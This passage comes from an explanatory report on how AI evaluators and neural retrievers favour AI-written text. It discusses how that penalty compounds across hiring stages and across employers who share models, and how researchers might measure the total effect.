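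Voting may also make the panel worse at recognizing good candidates. If the two small models chose at random, the vote would still cut any gap in half, because they would sometimes outvote the large model. But they would outvote it just as often when it had correctly picked the stronger candidate. Xu and colleagues report how far the bias fell, but not whether the panel still recognized good candidates.

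A partial fix helps more when it applies at every stage. In the five-stage example, raising the ratio at each stage from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase the overall ratio from 0.59 to 0.77.

### Promotion as a series of stages

Promotions within a company resemble stages of hiring spread over years. In 1996, Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated promotions in a company with several levels and found that a small bias against women in performance ratings could leave far fewer women than men at the top. The simulation became a standard example of how small biases accumulate.

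Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, repeated the simulation and found that the large gap depends on demanding assumptions: typical promotion cycles must continue for decades, and the average difference between men's and women's ratings must stay constant.

Two of the original researchers had already tested other explanations with a colleague. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) found that a bonus for men in performance ratings produced the largest gap between men and women, and that the company's size made little difference. Higher turnover among women and delays in their careers did not produce a large gap by themselves, but they could widen one that biased ratings had caused.

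Some simulations add other effects to a small repeated bias. Emory University's *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (2021) describes ten years of promotions at an imaginary company that undervalues women's performance by 3 percent. Some of the women who object to unfair treatment are also penalized for self-promotion, and stereotyping increases as the share of women falls. These effects contribute to any resulting gap, so the 3 percent doesn't account for all of it.

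Given the conditions that Meldgin and colleagues identified, the comparison with AI evaluators is weaker for careers than for hiring. Employers are unlikely to use the same model for decades, and a new model may have a different bias. An unassisted employee could also start using AI. But a hiring process may take only a few weeks, and an employer could easily use the same model with the same bias throughout.

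### Fair stages and a fair result

Employers can try to make each stage of hiring fair or only the final result. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls the first local fairness and the second global fairness, and proves that local fairness guarantees global fairness. This fits the product rule, since ratios of exactly 1 multiply to 1, but the guarantee needs exact equality at each stage. If each of five stages only just satisfies the four-fifths rule, the overall ratio is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33.

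Requiring fairness at every stage can lower the quality of the candidates selected. Emelianov and colleagues tested two-stage selection on three standard datasets, comparing the best selection that was fair at both stages with the best that was fair only at the end. The share of good candidates among those selected was up to 1.6 times as high when only the final result had to be fair. This looser rule lets an employer correct an early imbalance later, when it knows more about the candidates, but the early stage may be very unfair.

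Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show in *Fairness Under Composition* that individually fair stages can also combine into an unfair system. In one of their examples, a firm with job openings and a seller of household goods each choose fairly whom to target, but they compete for a single advertising slot. People the seller wants badly enough will never see the job ad, however qualified they are. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably establish whether the whole system is fair.

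*Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) offers a way to correct an existing process when the employer cannot replace its tests but can decide who advances after each one. The method calculates how likely a qualified person from each group is to pass every stage, then holds back some of the favored group after the first. If the pass rates in the five-stage example were those of qualified applicants, the employer would advance every unassisted applicant who passed the first stage and a random 59 percent of the assisted applicants who did. It would follow the test results from then on, and qualified applicants from both groups would have the same 1.8 percent chance of passing all five stages. The paper proves that, among policies that give qualified applicants from both groups equal chances, this one wastes the fewest final interviews on unqualified people.

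The method would be hard to apply to AI help because it turns away qualified people at random and requires the employer to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers can ask, but applicants who gain from AI help have a reason to hide it. Blum and colleagues also found that when employers cannot take group membership into account, fairness may require ignoring all the tests. Removing the bias from the evaluator therefore looks more practical than correcting for it afterward.

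Correcting for bias can improve selection. In *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-Stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*, Jia et al. (2024) tested a method that learns simple selection rules from past decisions. On adapted public datasets, it reduced their measure of unfairness by 38 percent and improved precision by 11.6 percent compared with the existing policy. The improvement depends on how good the existing policy was, so a particular employer's results could be very different.

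### When the penalties stop multiplying

The product rule always holds as arithmetic, but it is less certain that unassisted applicants face a new disadvantage at every stage. In three common situations, they may not.

If the same model judges the same text twice and gives the same answer, the second reading adds nothing to the disadvantage. Five such readings would leave the selection ratio at 0.90. If the employer instead used one fixed score and raised the cutoff at each of five stages so that half of the remaining assisted applicants passed, the result would be the same as a single strict cutoff. With bell-curve scores, about 3.1 percent of assisted applicants and 2.3 percent of unassisted ones would pass, a ratio of 0.75. That is worse than 0.90 because fewer applicants pass, but better than the 0.59 that would result if the 0.90 ratio applied anew at each stage. Real processes probably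 fall somewhere in between, since a model's answers can change with details such as the order of the options.

However, similar judgments at different stages can also undo a correction. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) models an algorithm that shortlists equal numbers of men and women from a pool with fewer women, after which a manager with no gender bias hires from the shortlist. To fill half the places from a smaller group, the algorithm has to lower its cutoff for women. If the manager's judgment is unrelated to the algorithm's, half of the people hired will be women. If the two agree perfectly, the manager ranks the extra women last and the equal shortlist has no effect on who gets hired.

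In simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms, equal shortlists helped least in jobs where the algorithm and the managers judged most alike. An employer that reserved shortlist places for unassisted applicants and then let the same model make the final choice would probably have the same problem. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest shortlisting candidates whom the manager would probably overlook but who would still be competitive by the manager's standards.

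In the second situation, later stages test skill directly. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are skilled. Among assisted applicants, a screen of application letters passes 60 percent of the skilled and 40 percent of the unskilled. Among unassisted applicants, it passes 55 and 35 percent. As before, 50 percent of assisted and 45 percent of unassisted applicants pass the screen. Those who pass then take a practical test, such as repairing a chair, which 90 percent of skilled people and 10 percent of unskilled people pass whether or not an AI wrote their letters. Of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 290 assisted and 265 unassisted pass both stages, a ratio of 0.91.

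The practical test slightly favors the unassisted group, because its members needed a stronger application to get that far, so a somewhat larger share of them are skilled. But further tests of the same kind could never raise the ratio above 0.92, because the letter screen has already turned away 25 more skilled people from the unassisted group than from the assisted one. Employers also rarely have tests this good. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* models the more usual case, in which an employer can't observe skill and has to estimate it from several noisy signals. If one of those signals is another piece of writing that a model scores, unassisted people could be penalized again.

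In the third situation, rejected people can apply elsewhere. In the five-stage example, an assisted applicant needs 22 applications for an even chance of at least one offer, and an unassisted applicant needs 38. After 20 applications, the assisted applicant has a 47 percent chance of an offer and the unassisted applicant 31 percent. After 100, the chances are 96 and 84 percent. The ratio of the unassisted applicant's chance to the assisted applicant's rises from 0.59 for one application to 0.66 after 20 and 0.88 after 100.

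Dwork and Ilvento analyze the same pattern in college admissions, where getting into at least one college matters most. They show that any two applicants' chances of doing so eventually converge as the number of applications grows, but the gap can widen first. In the hiring example, it grows from 1.3 percentage points after one application to 19 after about 40, then begins to shrink. Someone who can send only a few dozen applications may therefore stop when the gap is widest. These figures assume that each employer's decision is independent of the others'.

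## Many institutions using the same models, and how to measure the total effect

Applying to a hundred employers gives a person a hundred separate chances only if the employers judge separately. They don't under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes this situation mathematically. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) broadens the definition to include different systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model.

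Employers can end up in a monoculture without meaning to, because many buy screening software from the same few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues noted that 700 companies, including more than 30 percent of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor, HireVue, in 2021.

### Ten employers

Suppose ten employers each reject 70 percent of unassisted applicants and 60 percent of equally able assisted ones, and everybody applies to all ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject an unassisted applicant is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8 percent. For an assisted applicant it is 0.6 percent. If all ten use one model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them, so the chances rise to 70 and 60 percent.

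On average, an unassisted applicant gets three interviews and an assisted one gets four, whether the employers judge independently or share a model. When they judge independently, nearly everybody gets a few interviews. With the shared model, 30 percent of unassisted applicants get ten interviews each and the rest get none.

Real markets probably lie between these extremes, with the ten employers divided among several models. The table assumes that the models' decisions are independent and that at least one employer uses each model. The selection ratio here compares the two groups' chances of getting at least one interview.

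| Independent models among the ten employers | Unassisted applicants with no interview | Assisted applicants with no interview | Gap | Unassisted rate divided by assisted rate | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 2.2 points | 4.7 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 7.8% | 9.0 points | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 34.3% | 21.6% | 12.7 points | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 36.0% | 13.0 points | 1.4 | 0.80 |
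| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 1.2 | 0.75 |

Whether monoculture makes the inequality worse depends on the measure. An unassisted applicant is almost five times as likely as an assisted one to get no interview when the employers judge independently, but only 1.2 times as likely when they share a model. However, sharing a model widens the gap between their chances of getting no interview from about 2 percentage points to 10, and the selection ratio falls below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

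The percentage-point gap is a better guide to harm than the ratio because it measures how many people are affected. Of every thousand unassisted applicants, about 22 in the first row and 100 in the last get no interview because they lack AI help. The ratio is high in the first row mainly because so few people in either group get no interview. The gap peaks at two models, so an employer that moves away from the common model could widen it slightly even though both groups would be better off.

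In every row, all ten employers apply the same penalty to unassisted applicants, and the rows differ only in how much the rejections fall on the same individuals. A uniform penalty is plausible even where employers choose different vendors, because the vendors' models share a preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin also tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, especially favored each other's text and found no sign of it, but a test on a single pair of models has almost no statistical power.

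Human bias seems to be less uniform. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of large American employers in which 21 percent of the firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant who kept applying would therefore reach many fairer firms. If only five of the ten employers in the example penalized unassisted applicants, and all ten judged independently, 1.3 percent of these applicants would get no interview instead of 2.8 percent.

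### How often different systems make the same mistakes

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on which row of the table describes real systems. It studied commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that recognized emotions in faces, recognized spoken commands, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. For each task, the study used three years of records from three competing systems, covering eleven datasets in all. It counted "systemic failures", the cases that all three systems got wrong.

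To test whether the systems failed together more often than chance would explain, they compared this count with the count expected if the systems failed independently. The expected rate is the product of the three error rates. The table shows this calculation for four of the datasets.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong |
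|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The actual rate of systemic failure was higher than the expected rate in all eleven datasets. Better systems did little to help people whom every system failed. When Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI texts between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 cases that both rivals also got wrong, but it began to fail on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues examined, only 10 percent of the gains were on cases where both rivals failed, although such cases made up 27 percent of the possible gains.

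Some of the overlap exists because certain cases are hard for any system. The three systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion human labelers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labelers labeled the same way.

On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than those of two diagnostic models. But the models' errors overlapped most for patients with the darkest skin, where the rate of joint failure was 8.2 points above what independent errors would produce. For the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points below. The dermatologists' results did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing human judges with models may therefore not increase the overlap overall, but it can concentrate it on one group.

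Large language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for expecting competition between AI developers to produce independent judges, since employers will tend to buy the more accurate models.

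Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers judged independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20 percent got none, roughly the share that five or six independent employers would leave without an interview. The researchers caution that some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

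The most recent measurement, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), compared ten models from ten developers. It tested each as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as a post-trained model, which has been trained further to be a useful assistant. In each trial, a model saw a job vacancy and two invented candidates and chose one to call back. Bone and colleagues varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, while keeping the qualifications the same. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that candidate back less than half the time.

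The excluded share was 5.6 percent for base models and 17.3 percent for post-trained models. It would have been about 1 percent if each model had decided independently and at random whether to favor a candidate.

Most of the added agreement seems to be about merit. Post-training made the models' choices depend more on how well a candidate's titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy, so the models are more likely to all reject the same weak matches. But post-training also moved eight of the ten models against older candidates. The exclusion rate rose from 8.3 to 21.7 percent for the most excluded demographic group and from 2.9 to 12.2 percent for the least excluded. The gap between them grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points while the ratio shrank from 2.9 to 1.8, so these real models show the same pattern as the ten-employer example.

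The study is limited as evidence about hiring. It described candidates in short lists of traits, with no prose, and the candidates did not differ in their use of AI help. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so they are not current frontier models.

Different models' failures overlap, but the reason is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues tested the idea that shared components cause shared failures. With census and credit data, models trained on exactly the same examples usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Average accuracy was nearly identical, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the difference. Image models showed the opposite pattern, as separate models built from scratch failed on the same pictures more often than models adapted from a common one. The researchers suspected that the large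 common model, which had learned from far more varied data, was less prone to pick up quirks of the small dataset.

Many tasks have several equally accurate models that reach different decisions about the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on training such models so that their errors do not coincide. As a practical step in that direction, Bone and colleagues suggest that firms build their own post-training data instead of using the same public collections.

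### Who loses when employers judge alike

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that using the same algorithm can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

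If two firms use the same algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm had its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion of everyone who remains. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. Under fairly general conditions, after hiring its first choice, the committee does better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates again than to take the second name on its original list.

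*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that when an algorithm is only somewhat better than human evaluators, each of two competing firms can be better off using it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, although a more accurate algorithm also leaves weaker candidates for whichever firm hires second. The result covers two firms with one vacancy each, and it shows that such a loss is possible but not how common or large it is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a different model of a hiring market. It concludes that monoculture, where firms use the same algorithm, poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but it does not settle the question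 for other models.

Applicants as a group may even gain. In the ten-employer example, all ten would offer interviews to the same people, who can each take only one job. Employers with vacancies left would then have to return to applicants they had passed over. Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of market, with 60 applicants and 30 employers who each hire one person. Applicants who got jobs liked them better when all the employers used the same model than when the employers' preferences were random, because several employers wanted the same person, who could then choose among them. This agrees with earlier theoretical work by Peng and Garg.

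The simulation also tested the value of sending more applications. When employers ranked applicants at random, a person who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to get a job as a person who applied to one. When all employers used one model, that person was only about twice as likely, since the extra applications mostly got the same answer. This matters if AI agents can apply to hundreds of jobs for their users. Monoculture would reduce the advantage of sending many applications, which would help the furniture restorer if she has time to write only a few letters. But if the shared model rated her writing poorly, applying to other employers would be much less likely to help her.

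The average applicant may do well under monoculture, so an objection on applicants' behalf has to be about the people at the bottom of the shared ranking. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, can arbitrarily exclude a person in many contexts at once. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of equality, in which citizens must be able to relate to one another as equals. On their reading, losing one job or loan does a person no great wrong, but losing access to all of them does, because people need work, education and credit to take part in society as equals.

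This argument is strongest when the shared judgment is wrong. If there are more applicants than jobs, someone has to go without, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people can justifiably be rejected everywhere, such as aspiring lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. But a penalty for plain prose is harder to justify when hiring someone to repair furniture than when hiring someone to write advertisements.

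### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Counting the people whom every employer rejects shows how many are shut out, but not where the disadvantage enters. To find out, economists can use Bohren and colleagues' framework, which separates direct from systemic discrimination. In direct discrimination, an evaluator treats two people with identical files differently because of their group. In systemic discrimination, equally qualified people from different groups arrive with different files. For example, if the police treat Black people more harshly, more Black applicants will have criminal records, and an employer who applies the same rule about criminal records to everyone will still hire fewer Black applicants.

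The same framework can be adapted to AI assistance. Take two groups of people with the same underlying ability, and let *A*(label, file) be the average callback rate when the evaluator sees a particular label and a particular kind of file. Then

direct = *A*(assisted label, assisted file) − *A*(unassisted label, assisted file)

systemic = *A*(unassisted label, assisted file) − *A*(unassisted label, unassisted file)

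total = direct + systemic = *A*(assisted label, assisted file) − *A*(unassisted label, unassisted file)

The first line changes only the label, and the second changes only the file. Adding them cancels the middle term, so the total is the gap between the groups as they actually apply.

In most of the experiments on AI-written text, the evaluator saw no label, so the callback rate depends only on the file, direct discrimination is zero, and the whole gap is systemic. Bohren and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that systemic discrimination can arise from "disparate signaling technologies", meaning that one group has better ways to show its ability to an evaluator. An AI writing tool is one such technology. In another experiment, close to the case of AI prose, they showed how differences in the wording of recommendation letters for men and women can become discrimination in hiring for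 science and engineering jobs.

Labels can cause direct and systemic discrimination to have opposite signs. Suppose a model calls back 40 percent of assisted applicants when their letters are honestly labeled as AI-written, but would call back 45 percent if the same letters were labeled as human-written. A gap in this direction would fit the experiment with Queneau's styles, where an AI label lowered a text's appeal. Suppose the model also calls back 30 percent of unassisted applicants, whose letters are honestly labeled as human-written. Direct discrimination is then 40 − 45 = −5 points, a bias against assisted applicants. Systemic discrimination is 45 − 30 = 15 points in their favor, so the total is 10 points in their favor. An auditor who tested the model only by switching labels would conclude that it was biased against AI users.

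The restorer's file contains her letter and her record, which may be thin because earlier evaluators turned her down. A researcher could separate the effects of the two by giving the model her real record with an AI-written letter. The change in her callback rate would show how much of the gap came from her prose, and the rest would come from her record. Free access to a writing tool could remove the part due to prose immediately, but the part due to her record would take much longer to fade.

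Researchers often calculate the systemic part of discrimination by subtraction. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes it as total discrimination minus the expected direct part, and notes that it can reflect discrimination at earlier stages of life or in other areas. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) estimates that Black people earn $3,740 a year less because of total discrimination, of which $2,230 is direct. The systemic part is the remaining $1,500 or so, about 40 percent of the total, which a study that held the applicants' backgrounds constant would have missed.

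The decomposition does not determine who is at fault. An AI-written letter may win fairly because it mentions a skill that the applicant's own version left out, as some of the AI résumé summaries may have done. The resulting gap between two equally able people would still count as systemic discrimination. A fairer evaluator would not close this gap, but an application form that asked everyone about the skill might.

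### What audits of one tool miss

Most checks on hiring software examine a single tool. Kim and colleagues cite New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of a law requiring companies to audit their hiring algorithms, and note that researchers have done little work on correlations across models or on firms that share one. In the ten-employer example, an auditor would find the same selection ratio at every employer, 30/40 or 0.75, whether 2.8 percent or 70 percent of unassisted applicants were rejected by all ten. If a smaller penalty led each employer to reject 66 percent of unassisted applicants, the ratio would be 0.85 and every tool would pass the four-fifths rule. With a shared model, all ten employers would still reject the same 66 percent, compared with 1.6 percent rejected by all ten if the employers judged independently.

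Toups and colleagues give a simpler case. Three companies are hiring, and each wrongly rejects two of the same ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different pair, every candidate still has at least two companies interested. The error rate is 20 percent at every company in both cases.

Audits of single tools also tend to look for other kinds of bias. Xu and colleagues observe that work on fairness in hiring focuses on legally protected characteristics such as race and sex, and that existing audits do not directly address bias that arises when one AI system evaluates another's writing. Adding AI use as a category would let an auditor detect the penalty for unassisted applicants at each employer, but it would not show whether the same people are penalized everywhere or how the penalties multiply across hiring stages.

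Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardized audits that measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match. A firm cannot do this alone because it sees only its own decisions. Toups and colleagues add that no decision-maker is responsible for people whom every decision-maker rejects, so none has a reason to look for them.

### What a full measurement would need

A study of the total effect on unassisted people would have to do three difficult things: follow the same individuals across many employers, lenders or marketplaces; establish who used AI help; and measure ability in a way that does not depend on the writing.

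Privacy rules can make it hard or impossible to link one person's results at different institutions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest falling back on group averages, which need no linking. But in their own results on census data, they measured little overlap in failures at the level of racial groups and considerably more at the level of individuals. Averages for unassisted people as a group could likewise hide repeated failures for the same individuals.

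Applicants can hide their AI use, which ranges from correcting the spelling to writing the whole letter. Even human experts disagree about applicants' ability. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairs of résumés and jobs by hand for comparison with the models, and they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Without an independent measure of ability, a researcher cannot tell whether unassisted applicants fail because of their prose or because, for example, better-qualified people are also quicker to adopt AI.

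Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of universal failure by the rate expected if the systems were independent, so 1 means no more overlap than chance. This ratio works well for detecting monoculture. But with one shared model in the ten-employer example, it is about 25 for unassisted applicants (70 percent divided by 2.8 percent) and 99 for assisted ones (60 percent divided by 0.6 percent). Assisted applicants do better but have the higher ratio because their expected rate is so low. Comparisons between groups should therefore report the raw rates too.

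Recent studies have each covered part of the ground.

| Study | Evaluators compared | Varied AI help? | Basis for judging the applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 20 models, for the same résumés | No | Human ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs |
| Bone and colleagues | 10 model families, for the same candidates | No | Match of titles, degree and skills to the vacancy |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 models, in separate shortlist simulations | Yes | Same person entered with a human and an AI summary |

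No published study appears to combine the first two studies' count of people rejected everywhere with the third's comparison of assisted and unassisted applicants.

A controlled experiment could measure the total effect without linking anybody's private records. Researchers could recruit restorers who have all passed the same practical test and ask each to write an application letter unaided. An AI would then write a second letter for each restorer from the same facts. The researchers would send both versions to ten screening systems and count how many people all ten rejected with each version. Varying the label on the letters would separate the direct part of the effect from the systemic part. Bommasani and colleagues note that measurements of this kind require only the ability to submit inputs and see the results.

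The experiment would need a large sample if the systems turned out to be nearly independent. With a thousand restorers and the figures from the first row of the ten-employer table, about 28 people would be rejected everywhere with their own letters and 6 with the AI's. Bommasani and colleagues found that the number of people whom every system fails varies a good deal between training runs, even in tightly controlled tests. The experiment would also cover only one round of applications, so it could not measure how much of the disadvantage carries over into the next.

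## Search and ranking systems that place AI-written text higher

An AI evaluator can only choose among the texts it receives, and when there are thousands of candidates, a search system usually selects those few texts. If a buyer's assistant searches for restored oak chairs and reads only the first five listings, a restorer in sixth place loses the sale before any model compares her writing with her rival's. Source bias therefore takes effect before chat models choose between texts, and it can exclude people whom those models would have treated fairly.

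### How a neural retriever ranks

Older search methods such as BM25 match the words of a query with the words of each document and give rare words more weight. A neural retriever tries to compare meanings. It uses a language model, often a small one such as Google's BERT, to turn the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 is a common length). It turns every document into a vector of the same length, then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

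score(*q*, *d*) = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*₇₆₈*d*₇₆₈

The system can compute the document vectors in advance, so each query requires only one new vector. It then ranks the documents by score. Many systems pass the top results to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each document.

Rewording a document moves its vector slightly. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with the query at (0.8, 0.6) and the restorer's listing at (0.70, 0.50). Her score would be 0.86. If an AI rewrite moved the listing to (0.70, 0.55), its score would be 0.89 and it would rank above the original. A margin ten times larger or smaller would produce the same order. The calculation doesn't take the author into account, so source bias appears only if AI writing tends to move vectors in a direction that raises their scores.

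### Matched passages

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* and designed the test that later studies have used. They took 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), all written by people, and had Llama 2 rewrite each one with no other instructions. Since a rewrite has almost the same meaning as its original, it should answer the same queries equally well. The researchers then mixed the two versions and checked which one the retrievers ranked higher.

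The AI rewrites had an advantage only when they competed with the human abstracts. When a retriever called TAS-B searched only the human abstracts, it put a relevant one first for 52.7 percent of queries, compared with 50.7 percent when it searched only the AI versions. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the mixed test. The table shows how often each retriever ranked the human or the AI version of a relevant passage first, and the selection ratio between the two.

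| Retriever | Abstracts: human first | Abstracts: AI first | Ratio | Wikipedia: human first | Wikipedia: AI first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% | 0.62 | 22.2% | 29.1% | 0.76 |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% | 0.63 | 25.7% | 27.6% | 0.93 |
| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% | 0.77 | 25.9% | 32.5% | 0.80 |

Dai and colleagues found that re-rankers were even more biased toward AI-written text than the retrievers that feed them. *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to a benchmark of 16 datasets. By contrast, earlier work found that the bias of keyword search varies, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

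### From rank to exposure

Search researchers usually assume that attention falls with rank and give the text at rank *i* a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*). The weights for ranks 1 to 5 are 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. These weights are a convention, and real readers may give lower results more or less attention. A system that reads only the top five passages has a much sharper cutoff, since it gives the fifth full weight and the sixth none.

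The same preference can therefore reduce exposure by different amounts. Suppose two equally relevant listings have adjacent ranks, and the AI-written one comes first 60 percent of the time. If they compete for ranks 1 and 2, the human-written listing gets 91 percent of the AI-written listing's exposure under the usual weights. If they compete for ranks 5 and 6 and an assistant reads only the first five listings, it gets 67 percent.

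The restorer's disadvantage grows when several rivals use AI. If she and six rivals have equally relevant listings in random order, her listing has an average weight of 0.52 and is among the first five 71 percent of the time. If all six rivals use AI and the ranking always puts their listings above hers, her listing's weight falls to 0.33, and an assistant that reads only the first five listings never reaches it.

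Measured gaps are smaller than in that extreme case. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the usual weights to divide the exposure in the first five results between human and AI text. They tested five retrievers trained on relevance labels, which are people's judgments of which passages answer which queries. On 14 of the Cocktail datasets, AI text got the larger share in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. On average, human text got about 45% of the exposure and AI text about 55%, a selection ratio of roughly 0.8. The largest gap was on a collection of COVID-19 research, where one retriever gave human text only a third of the exposure.

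### Similar architecture and predictable text

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers find AI text easier to process because both come from language models. They found that AI text had a more focused meaning with less noise and was more predictable. Researchers measure predictability by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per word. A perplexity of 10 means that a model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Huang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 15.0 for human text and 11.1 for AI text in web passages.

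Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that low perplexity causes the bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which ANCE scored as more relevant. In three datasets, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8.

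They then estimated the size of the effect in two steps, predicting each text's perplexity from its source and then its relevance score from the predicted perplexity. The 18 estimates covered six retrievers on three datasets. Ten were negative and statistically significant, and two were positive but not significant.

These estimates are weaker evidence than they look. With only two sources, human and AI, each estimate amounts to the average difference in score divided by the average difference in perplexity. AI text has lower perplexity, so the estimate is negative whenever AI text scores higher, whatever the reason. It shows that perplexity is the cause only if rewriting changes nothing else that affects the score.

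Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the effect. A retriever usually starts as a language model that has learned to fill in missing words, and is then trained further to match queries with documents. Under three simplifying assumptions, they prove that the two kinds of training push a document's vector in related directions, so text that is easy to predict also tends to score as relevant. The theory implies that a better language model makes a better retriever but also a more biased one.

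Other tests found little connection between perplexity and the ranking of individual texts. Huang and colleagues compared perplexity with relevance scores across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. The correlations were between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in relevance scores. Such a weak relationship might still be enough to determine which of two texts with the same meaning ranks higher, since little else differs between them.

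Xion and Nejdl tested such pairs. They measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and counted how often the more predictable version also got the higher score. The results were close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and for Contriever on the scientific abstracts the figure was 42.2 percent. However, to measure perplexity they had to attach part of BERT to a network that had since changed in training, which may have made the measurements noisy.

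### What relevance labels teach

Retrievers can learn without human labels, for instance by treating neighboring passages as a match. Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers after such training and again after training on MS MARCO, a large public set of queries with labeled passages. If architecture caused the bias toward AI-written text, it should have appeared in the first test.

The table gives the difference between how often the human and AI versions ranked first, as a percentage of the average of the two. Negative numbers mean the AI version came first more often.

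| Retriever | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, four of the eight results favored human text and four favored AI text. Afterward, seven favored AI text. Three of the eight results moved toward human text, although Xion and Nejdl describe a consistent shift toward AI text. Training on MS MARCO seems to have moved the retrievers toward a similar preference for AI text, regardless of their initial preference.

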